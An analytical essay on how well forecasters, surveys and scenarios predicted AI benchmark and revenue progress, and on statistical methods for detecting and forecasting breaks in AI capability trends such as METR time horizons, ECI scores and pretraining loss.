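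The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, where models and people give probabilities for real future events. In the institute's survey, published in February 2026 and discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Pundits had disagreed even more widely. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, quotes the statistician Nate Silver's guess of 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen's of one to two. The three researchers extended a straight line through past scores and projected late 2026.

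The trend line has done best so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared before the autumn of 2026. The panel's question remains open, because parity doesn't show that the models are better than superforecasters and the margins of error overlap. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, while the models keep getting newer. It would prefer a contest in which both sides can update their forecasts.

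Readers also need to check what the members of such panels were estimating. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a critic noticed that the institute had presented predictions of how votes would split between several scenarios as the probabilities of those scenarios. The institute changed its report.

Surveys of AI researchers cover longer periods. Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran the first in 2016, and Cotra and Piper describe its forecasts as reasonably well calibrated. Game-playing and robotics then advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, while language and programming advanced faster. The 2022 survey was less accurate. Researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and reported at least a 50% chance that AI would reach several milestones by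 2028, such as building a payment-processing website on its own. It is hard to show that a forecast in this form was too slow, because it is still consistent with a milestone being reached early.

The forecasts in the next survey, in December 2024, were more clearly wrong. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium list. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. The age-based and base-rate methods also did poorly. At Bergal's rate of 0.6% a year per conjecture, the chance that anyone would solve one of the six open Millennium problems reached 50% only around 2044, ten years before the researchers' date but 18 years after OpenAI's solution.

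### Testing Todd's diagnosis

Todd concludes that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress, superforecasters and the public most of all and experts less so, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who took the executives' six-month predictions and assumed they would take six to 18 months to come true would have done quite well.

The timing of the review exaggerates this pattern. Many of the forecasts are for the end of 2026, and record scores can't fall, so a reviewer in October can already identify some forecasts as too low but none as too high. Suppose a panel makes 20 such forecasts, ten too low and ten too high, and actual scores have already passed six of the low ones by October. The reviewer would find six errors, all in the same direction, even though the panel had no bias. Todd's list also includes a forecast that may prove too high, $225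 billion in revenue for the end of 2026, which nobody could score in October.

Forecasts whose dates have passed don't have this problem. All four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were higher than both groups expected. Most LEAP members thought workers would be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But in the AI Digest survey, only two of the five benchmark medians were substantially too low, and one was too high. These cases are evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate AI, though less consistently than the October list suggests. The size of the misses is better evidence than their number, because a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, with three months still to go, would be a serious error in any sample.

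Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. Todd was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and so settled about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought in percentage points when log-odds would have been better. The first was a departure from trend extrapolation and the second applied it on the wrong scale, so on this account simple extrapolation on the right scale would have been more accurate than Todd's forecasts.

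FrontierMath only partly supports this. A forecaster at the end of 2025 who measured the trend in log-odds from o3's 24% in December 2024 would have predicted 55% for September 2026. Starting from the 2% score of November 2024 would have given 89%, close to the actual 94%. Using log-odds helped, but the choice of starting point mattered more, and the rule doesn't specify which to use.

### A scenario that ran too fast

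*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's figures with what happened. Both helped write the scenario, so this is a self-assessment, but they published their calculations. They scored each quantity by its pace relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 matches the scenario, and at a pace of 0.65, a change that takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

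Overall, they found a pace of about 0.65 in February 2026 and about 0.75 in an update that July. Counting every prediction separately, instead of averaging by category first, would have raised the February figure to a mean of 0.75 or a median of 0.84, but they consider that method a worse guide.

Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. Its revenue, however, was about $20 billion a year when the scenario had $18 billion, and the gap then widened. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

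The scenario's accuracy on time horizons depends heavily on which version of its forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario. But the graph that the team originally published contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and actual growth was 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

The scenario's writers describe it as their most likely single course of events, which is different from a median forecast. They expected delays to be more common than early arrivals, so a pace below 1 was unsurprising, and a reader who wanted a date to plan around should have added some time to the scenario's dates from the start.

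### Detailed forecasts by people who knew the field

In August 2021, the month Steinhardt's contest opened, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that told the story of AI's future year by year. He started with the technology of the time, asked what the obvious next step would be, then assumed that answer was right and asked again. Collier (2026) went through the results with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

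Several of the essay's predictions were close to what happened. It predicted that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to cover training runs costing over $100 million, that the excitement in 2025 would be about letting models work longer before answering rather than making them bigger, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. It also predicted a contest between the United States and China over chips, but dated it two years too late.

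The failed predictions have less in common. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps with their own technology, which didn't happen. He expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did and ease the shortage by 2024. He thought developers would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web-research problems instead. He predicted hundreds of millions of chatbot users for 2026, which was too low.

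The essay is hard to score because it gave few numbers and no probabilities. People also remember it because so much of it came true, while essays from 2021 that went wrong have been forgotten. A story with many parts is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If 20 steps each have an independent 80% chance, all of them come true about 1% of the time. The essay also wasn't purely an inside view, since Kokotajlo estimated the sizes of future models by extending trends from Cotra's work.

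Cotra's yearly forecasts are easier to check. For 2025, Cotra entered the AI Digest survey and came third. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports forecasting too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low on revenue, which Cotra had forecast at $17 billion. People are usually criticized for the opposite, underrating benchmarks and overrating usefulness.

For 2026, some of Cotra's medians were simple trends. The top ECI score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra forecast 169. At that rate, the score should have been about 167 by September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The time-horizon forecast, as described earlier, already looked far too low by March. A single year can thus be on trend by one measure and well ahead of it by another. (Epoch AI added benchmarks to the index during the year, so the close match on the ECI may be partly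 luck.)

Cotra also listed ten tasks, five with about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of 2026 and five with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should be able to do about five of the ten by then. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports progress as of mid-August. Models had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's IMO, and could probably make a simple visual novel. From the harder list, they had arguably produced publishable mathematics, though perhaps not the finished paper. No AI had planned a wedding, and it was unclear whether one could organise a child's birthday party.

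Cotra expected five successes by December, and there were four by August, which is only slightly ahead of schedule. Cotra had the impression that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, mostly because of mathematics, but warned against raising the odds of more extreme events to match. The tasks had to be easy to specify, and AI tends to do well on such tasks.

The table sets these results beside the simple rule that came closest in each case.

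| Test | Period ahead | Error of the people | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 contest, MATH and MMLU | 9 to 10 months | 38 and 11 points too low | No change, but it did worse than the people |
| 2022 tournament, all 38 questions | Up to 3 years | Individuals less accurate than both rules | Trend extrapolation |
| 2022 tournament, MATH (experts) | About 2 years | 15 points too low | Trend in log-odds, 4 points too high |
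| 2022 tournament, carbon removal | About 2 years | 32 to 60 times too high | No change |
| Survey for 2025, five benchmarks | 1 year | From 7 points too high to 20 too low | Trend extrapolation, about as good as the median |
| Survey for 2025, AI revenue | 1 year | About half the actual figure | Trend from an up-to-date figure, still too low |
| Todd's LEAP forecast, FrontierMath | 16 months | At least 62 points too low | Trend in log-odds, if started from 2% |
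| LEAP, parity in forecasting | 2 to 7 years | Probably too late | Straight line through past scores |
| Researchers' survey, Millennium problem | 30 years | 28 years too late | Base rate, 18 years too late |
| *AI 2027*, figures for 2025 | Up to 9 months | Events at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace | Varied; no change on SWE-bench Verified |
| Cotra's forecast for 2026, ECI | 1 year | About on track by September | Trend extrapolation, which gave the same forecast |

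## Telling a change of regime from noise

Todd chose a forecast halfway between two trends because it was unclear whether the faster one would last. Anyone who extrapolates a trend faces the same decision when several new results in a row are above the trend line. If progress has sped up, most of the old data no longer apply. But the old data are still the best guide if the high results were due to chance, and a forecaster who discards them will overestimate future progress.

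### Why a bent line always fits the past

A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its level and its slope. A line with one bend has four, because the analyst also chooses the date of the bend and the slope after it. A bent line with the same slope on both sides is a straight line, so the best bent line always fits past data at least as well as the best straight one. It usually fits better even when the underlying trend hasn't changed, because the two extra numbers let it fit some of the noise.

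*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* is an analysis of METR's time horizons on the forum LessWrong. One reader objected that adding a parameter to a trend line can always make it pass through the last point. Suppose scores have risen steadily and the latest model, released three months after the previous one, scores three points above the line by chance. A line that bends at the previous model treats those three points as an extra 12 points of growth a year, so its forecast for six months after the latest model is nine points too high.

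One remedy is to charge the bent line for its extra numbers. The analysis used a standard formula for this, the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), where lower is better:

BIC = n × ln(average squared error) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of fitted parameters. With 20 AI models as data points, the bend's two extra parameters add about 6 to the BIC's penalty term, so the bend must cut the squared error by at least 26% to lower the BIC. With ten models, it must cut the error by at least 37%.

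The same reader thought this penalty arbitrary and preferred to start from explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 against a break, and update them on the data. The two approaches are similar, because if the model with a break has a BIC lower by D, the odds in favour of a break are multiplied by roughly e^(D/2). A difference of 6 would therefore turn odds of 4 to 1 against into about 5 to 1 in favour. Both approaches overstate the evidence for a break if the analyst tried many dates and kept the best one, since testing more dates makes it more likely that noise will look like a break at one of them.

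The other remedy is to backtest the bend on data that wasn't used to fit it. An *expanding-window test* repeats the backtest each time the analyst adds a data point. The line that bent to reach a lucky last point would do badly on this test. But a real bend can only do well on it once enough models have come out after the bend.

### How many releases it takes

A small calculation gives an idea of how many. Suppose the leading score on some index has been rising by 8 points a year and starts rising by 16, roughly what happened to the ECI in 2024. A new leading model comes out every three months, and scores typically miss the line by 3 points. If the analyst fits one line to n models before the break and another to n models after it, then

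typical error in the change of slope = (noise ÷ years between releases) × √(24/(n³ − n))

The true change is 8 points a year. The analyst detects it if the estimate is at least 1.96 times the typical error, a threshold that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no change.

| Models on each side | Time since the break | Typical error, points a year | Chance of detecting the doubled slope |
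|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | 7.6 | 18% |
| 6 | 18 months | 4.1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 years | 2.6 | 86% |
| 10 | 30 months | 1.9 | 99% |

So an analyst needs about eight quarterly releases, or two years, to be fairly sure of noticing that progress has doubled in speed. Monthly releases with the same noise would shorten this only to 16 months, because the analyst would then need 16 of them. Four quarterly releases would be enough if a long record had already established the old slope and the analyst could rule out a sudden jump in level. These figures assume that the analyst knows when the break happened and how large the noise is, so detection usually takes longer in practice.

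### The time-horizon trend and its revisions

METR's trend followed this pattern. When Kwa, West and colleagues published the seven-month doubling time in March 2025, they had already noticed a steeper trend among models from 2024 onward, but they had only about half a dozen of those models. METR then rebuilt the test because most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). With the larger set of tasks, the recent doubling time was three to four months, depending on the starting year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

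It is easier to show that a slope has changed than to say when it changed. The LessWrong analysis tested the bend by refitting both lines several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The bent line had the better BIC, and the median date for the break was late April 2024. Half of the estimates fell between late February and early May of that year, but 5% put the break at the start of 2023 or earlier.

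The date of the break limits its possible causes. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, about five months after the median break date, and several non-reasoning models were already on the faster trend line. One reader suggested that developers were using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers before they used it to produce long reasoning, and noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software. A break in mid-2024 would also fit the data reasonably well. A forecaster can therefore be much more confident that something changed in 2024 than that one particular invention caused the change.

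Some of the apparent acceleration could come from how METR measures time horizons. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so models passing through that range would seem to speed up even if they improved steadily. The best models left that range before early 2025, when the longest horizon was about 50 minutes. If measurement had caused all of the acceleration, growth should then have slowed. Instead, the longest horizon rose to about five hours by November 2025, doubling every three and a half months.

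Errors in the human times tend to affect METR's time horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several treatments of failed attempts and uncertain task times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. It could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

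### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The most thorough test of the 2024 break is the one Epoch AI published in April 2026. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. To each of these the researchers fitted eight curves, listed here roughly from slowest growth to fastest:

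1. a single straight line;
2. two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others;
3. a line with at most one bend, if the BIC justified it;
4. a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time;
5. a quadratic curve;
6. a power law;
7. an exponential;
8. a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

They prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can create a bend. One version counted only record-setting models, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used a value for every day, so that a busier release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress. They also checked whether the winning curve depended on a few data points, by dropping one model or a tenth of the data at a time. They counted any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best.

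Progress had accelerated on the first three measures under every method of preparing the data. The best predictor was the pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but can't distinguish steady progress at a higher rate from continuing acceleration. The two possibilities lead to nearly the same forecast over six months but very different forecasts over five years.

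The winning curve also relied partly on hindsight. It required separating reasoning models from the rest, a distinction nobody would have made before the first ones appeared. An analyst in early 2024 would have had no second group to fit. The test is therefore better evidence of which description is best now than of whether a forecaster could have predicted the break.

An estimate of the new slope has to exclude the jump in level. Suppose scores rise by 10 points in four months, and 6 of those points are a one-time jump. A line through the first and last scores gives growth of 30 points a year, but the other 4 points amount to a lasting rate of 12 points a year.

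A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, which would make this a real exception. It also warns that only about a year of data predates reasoning models. Under the assumptions of the table above, four quarterly releases before a break would give at most a 32% chance of detecting a doubled slope, however many models came later, so the missing break is weak evidence that progress on this index didn't accelerate.

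The three measures whose trends did change mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's November update added open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models do worse on such tasks, but not whether they are improving at them faster than before.

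Naam (2026) makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap alone wouldn't affect an estimate of the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is too short to establish a slope by the standard applied to every other series here. The slower growth is still a good reason not to assume that a break in benchmark scores comes with an equal break in ordinary work.

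The evidence for the 2024 break is strong. Developers changed how they trained models at about that time. Measures with different units and scoring methods began rising faster within the same few months, though they shared many kinds of task. Most importantly, the faster rate has continued through more than two years of new models, which would not have happened if the break were noise.

### How long the simple rules stayed wrong

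In June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ECI score of 130, no forecaster could yet have detected the break. Cotra later put the new slope at 15.5 points a year. If that was double the old slope, the old one was about 7.75 points a year.

| Rule applied in June 2024 | August 2025 | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Old slope | 139 | 142 | 147 |
| New slope (known only later) | 148 | 153 | 165 |
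| Actual best score | 150 | 154 | 166 |

Extending the old slope predicted much better than assuming no change, but its error kept growing. The extended line would have reached 150 in January 2027, 17 months after GPT-5 did. Counting past breaks wouldn't have helped much, because after five years without one, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 7 chance of a break in the next year, which justifies some caution about the line but not a higher forecast.

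The seven-month doubling of time horizons also failed to hold. Extrapolating from 50 minutes in February 2025 gives 2.7 hours in February 2026, but METR measured about 12 hours that month. The trend would have reached 12 hours in May 2027.

Refitting a trend line with each new model is a slow way to detect a change in slope. Suppose a series has five years of evenly spaced data before its slope doubles. A single straight line through all the data is only 7% steeper one year after the break and 20% steeper after two, and it takes five years to get halfway to the new slope. A random walk with drift adapts faster, but its estimated slope is still only 17% steeper after one year and 29% after two. Using all the data worked best for the cost series in Farmer and Lafond's study, but it makes forecasts slow to adjust after a real break.

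### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A more recent break looks much larger. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as before, based on 13 models in total. The multiple depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten.

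The old slope is an average of two very different periods. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's data, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Those models came out within a year of each other, so the loss was then falling at least half as fast as in 2026. Two years later, it was still 0.902 for o3. The recent fall is seven times as fast as an average that includes this near-standstill, but it is closer to OpenAI's pace in 2022 and early 2023. Some of the early difference may also be an artefact, since Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

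In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests instead that the loss broke from its trend because earlier gains arrived late, which would not require a lasting change in the speed of research. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply a backlog of ordinary improvements and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. The five or six months from that model to GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for several larger training runs. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as an established fact.

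The two explanations lead to different forecasts. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.761, an average of 0.041 a year. If the recent drop came mostly from a backlog, the loss should return to about that rate once the backlog runs out and reach roughly 0.72 by November 2027. If the new slope lasts, the loss should reach about 0.61 by then. An unreleased OpenAI model already had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026, and Cotra and Denain left it out of their fit, so it is a small test of whether the new slope lasts. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, a drop that would have taken 16 months at the pre-2026 rate. The fast phase therefore hadn't ended by November, although a backlog large enough for one more model would also explain this.

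Anthropic's figures suggest that OpenAI's pause accounts for much of the bend. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the values needed to calculate the rates.

| Anthropic models | Period | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2023 to February 2025 | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
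| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | February 2025 to April 2026 | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Mythos Preview to an unreleased model | April to November 2026 | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

The last rate is a little too high because it compares a released model with an unreleased one, and even so it is only 2.4 times the first. METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026 but finds it less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had no pause as long as OpenAI's. The companies measure loss on different text, so an analyst can't compare the levels and can only roughly compare changes in the two rates. But both series sped up in the same year, which is harder to explain by a backlog at one company.

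### Why capability scores show no matching break

If better pretraining makes better models, the ECI's trend should also have changed in early 2026. METR found no break in that trend or in its own combined score, the METR Capability Index (MCI). The history of reasoning models gives a first clue. The table uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, with values from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
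|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, ability rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 and ability rose by 27 points, but over a longer period, so ability grew faster when the loss was nearly flat.

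In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they finish. Improving this ability can raise benchmark scores even without progress in pretraining, and the share of OpenAI's gains that came from each source has varied over time. Models can write as much as they need on the ECI and the MCI, so these indexes combine both gains. Suppose longer reasoning contributes 13 points in one year and pretraining 2, and the next year they contribute 5 and 10. The index rises by 15 points each year, even though pretraining's contribution has grown fivefold.

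METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It has some support, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. A stricter test would compare scores under a fixed limit on output. If the explanation is right, those scores should show a bend in 2026. Until someone runs that test, a forecaster shouldn't raise an ECI forecast sevenfold, or even twofold, because of the loss data alone.

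### Did progress at Anthropic double?

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best-resourced attempt so far to measure an acceleration inside one company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

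METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, accounts for random noise but assumes that METR's chosen method is right. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. With models from every developer included, the estimate was 1.4. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's warning that tuning models to benchmarks, or unusually slow progress at Anthropic in the earlier period, could have inflated the 1.9 estimate.

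METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying the material could help other developers. The redactions don't make METR's published conclusions wrong, but outsiders can't check the most important evidence for them and have to treat them partly as expert judgement.

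In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart with different groups of models. dprkay found that the published scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had rejected a jump without a change in slope. A forecaster who treats the jump as part of the slope will overestimate the following year's scores.

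Data from after the investigation offer a first check on the acceleration. METR's faster slope is about 29 points a year, which makes the older one about 15. Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 181.8 in September. Two months later, the faster slope would put the score at 186.6 and the older one at 184.3. The November model scored 186.3. That fits the acceleration, but it is only one model, and the 2.3-point gap between the forecasts is little more than the 1.7 points that dprkay found between versions of what appeared to be the same model.

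The cause of the speed-up matters more for forecasting than its exact size. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If AI is speeding up its own development, better models could bring further acceleration.

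The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, arguing that the 2024 acceleration in top ECI scores came from OpenAI. When the scores are separated by company, OpenAI's slope roughly doubled that year, and OpenAI overtook the others and for a while set the trend for the whole field. Anthropic's slope didn't change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up. Each company therefore had one speed-up of similar size, and Anthropic's may simply come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

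This would make the frontier trend a combination of several companies' trends. Suppose one company goes from 8 points a year to 16, and another later goes from 10 to 20 and takes the lead. Each company has doubled its rate, but the frontier rate goes from 8 to 16 to 20, so the second break is a rise of only 25%. A forecaster who doubled the frontier rate at each break would expect 32. The argument also fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when it included all developers, although METR offers other explanations.

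Late reinforcement learning is only part of the explanation, because Anthropic's base models improved too. Their pretraining loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. METR, which saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, still judged AI assistance the main cause. But nostalgebraist's explanation relies only on a cause that everyone agrees existed, and it predicts that Anthropic's slope will now stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did. If Anthropic's slope steepens again, or if OpenAI's ability scores show a second break, AI assistance becomes the much better explanation. For now, it looks likely that Anthropic's rate has doubled, but there is little support in the public data for a rate that keeps doubling.

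### Slowdowns that did not come

Predicted breaks can also be slowdowns. In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the next generation of models was improving less than developers had hoped. The following month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end. Many people concluded that AI progress was about to level off.

People who said progress had stalled had better evidence than they knew, because OpenAI's unpublished loss figures had barely moved since GPT-4 and Anthropic's loss was 0.279 for three Sonnet models in a row. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 with a clearly lower loss, scored below the earlier and smaller o1. A shortage of new text was a plausible cause. But the three Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140.5 on the AECI while their loss did not change, and o3 reached 149 in April 2025. The claim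 was therefore right about one input at two companies, but not about what the models could do. Raschka, who had argued against it at the time, thinks pretraining had merely become boring compared with reinforcement learning. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly again, so the claim was no longer true of loss either.

In 2025, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made a more careful prediction of a slowdown, one that accepted the 2024 break. It attributed the acceleration to reinforcement learning rapidly catching up with pretraining in its use of compute. Once it had caught up, which seemed close, growth would return to the old rate, and the acceleration would have moved the time-horizon trend forward by less than a year. The reasoning is sound, and the prediction may yet prove right. But the doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November 2026, and the 12-hour measurement in February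 2026 was already 15 months ahead of the old trend line drawn from the start of 2025.

The failed predictions of a slowdown suggest that a plausible cause is not enough to show that a trend has changed. People who predicted an end to scaling could name a cause, but they relied on a single measure and a few disappointing models, and the results of new models soon proved them wrong. A real slowdown would be no easier to confirm than a speed-up, and perhaps harder, because rarer records would provide fewer data points. If AI progress halved in speed in December 2026, a forecaster who saw a new record every three months would need until about the end of 2028 to be reasonably sure of it from the scores alone.

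## Making a forecast that allows for a break

It can take two years of scores to confirm that a trend has changed, and most forecasts are due sooner. A forecaster doesn't have to bet on the old slope or the new one, though. They can treat several slopes as possible and give each a probability. In order, the steps are:

1. Fix the question and the scale.
2. Write down the no-change forecast and the trend forecast before considering anything else.
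3. Estimate the chance that the trend breaks within the forecast period.
4. Add a slower and a faster slope to the current one, and give each a weight.
5. Check the results against what chips, money and time allow.
6. Set dates for revising the forecast, and note what each slope predicts for those dates.

The first step can matter more than all the others. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that the best AI in September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own research work. A forecast of "the AI time horizon" that doesn't specify the kind of work could therefore be wrong by a factor of 133 before any trend is extrapolated.

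### How often trends break

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which covers 38 technological trends, provides a base rate for the third step. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 brings 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend. They called a jump of at least 100 years large, and called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new value an obvious departure.

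They found jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate in 20 of the 38 trends, and large, robust jumps in 12 (32%). Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. For example, nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while earlier explosives had reached about twice its power.

The 32% is too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes collecting about 90 suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. Suppose 5% of all trends contain such a jump, but people are ten times as likely to suggest one that does. Then 34% of the suggested trends would contain a jump. The forum essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* also gives 32%, and a reply to it raised the related problem that some of the essay's categories,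 such as robotics, are so broad that a jump within one is weak evidence of the chance for any single technology.

A forecaster also needs a rate per year. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or 0.1%, but some of its trends include centuries in which little happened. The rate can instead be estimated from the share of new records that were large, robust jumps, which was about 1.4%. With four new leading AI models a year, that would give about a 5.5% chance of such a jump each year.

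Neither figure fits recent AI breaks, which were mostly changes in slope rather than jumps in level. For a series that doubles every 3.6 months, even a jump equal to ten years of progress would be a ten-billion-fold increase. METR's 12-hour measurement was only 15 months ahead of the old trend, so AI Impacts would not have counted it as a jump.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) made a quick count of sharp changes in the rate of progress in the same data. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace suggests that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but warns that this needs checking before anyone relies on it. The two AI trends in the study,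 chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more.

The number of jumps also depends on the trend the researchers expected. The size of British warships jumped more than a dozen times between 1637 and 1876 relative to a linear or exponential trend, but not at all relative to a hyperbolic one, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

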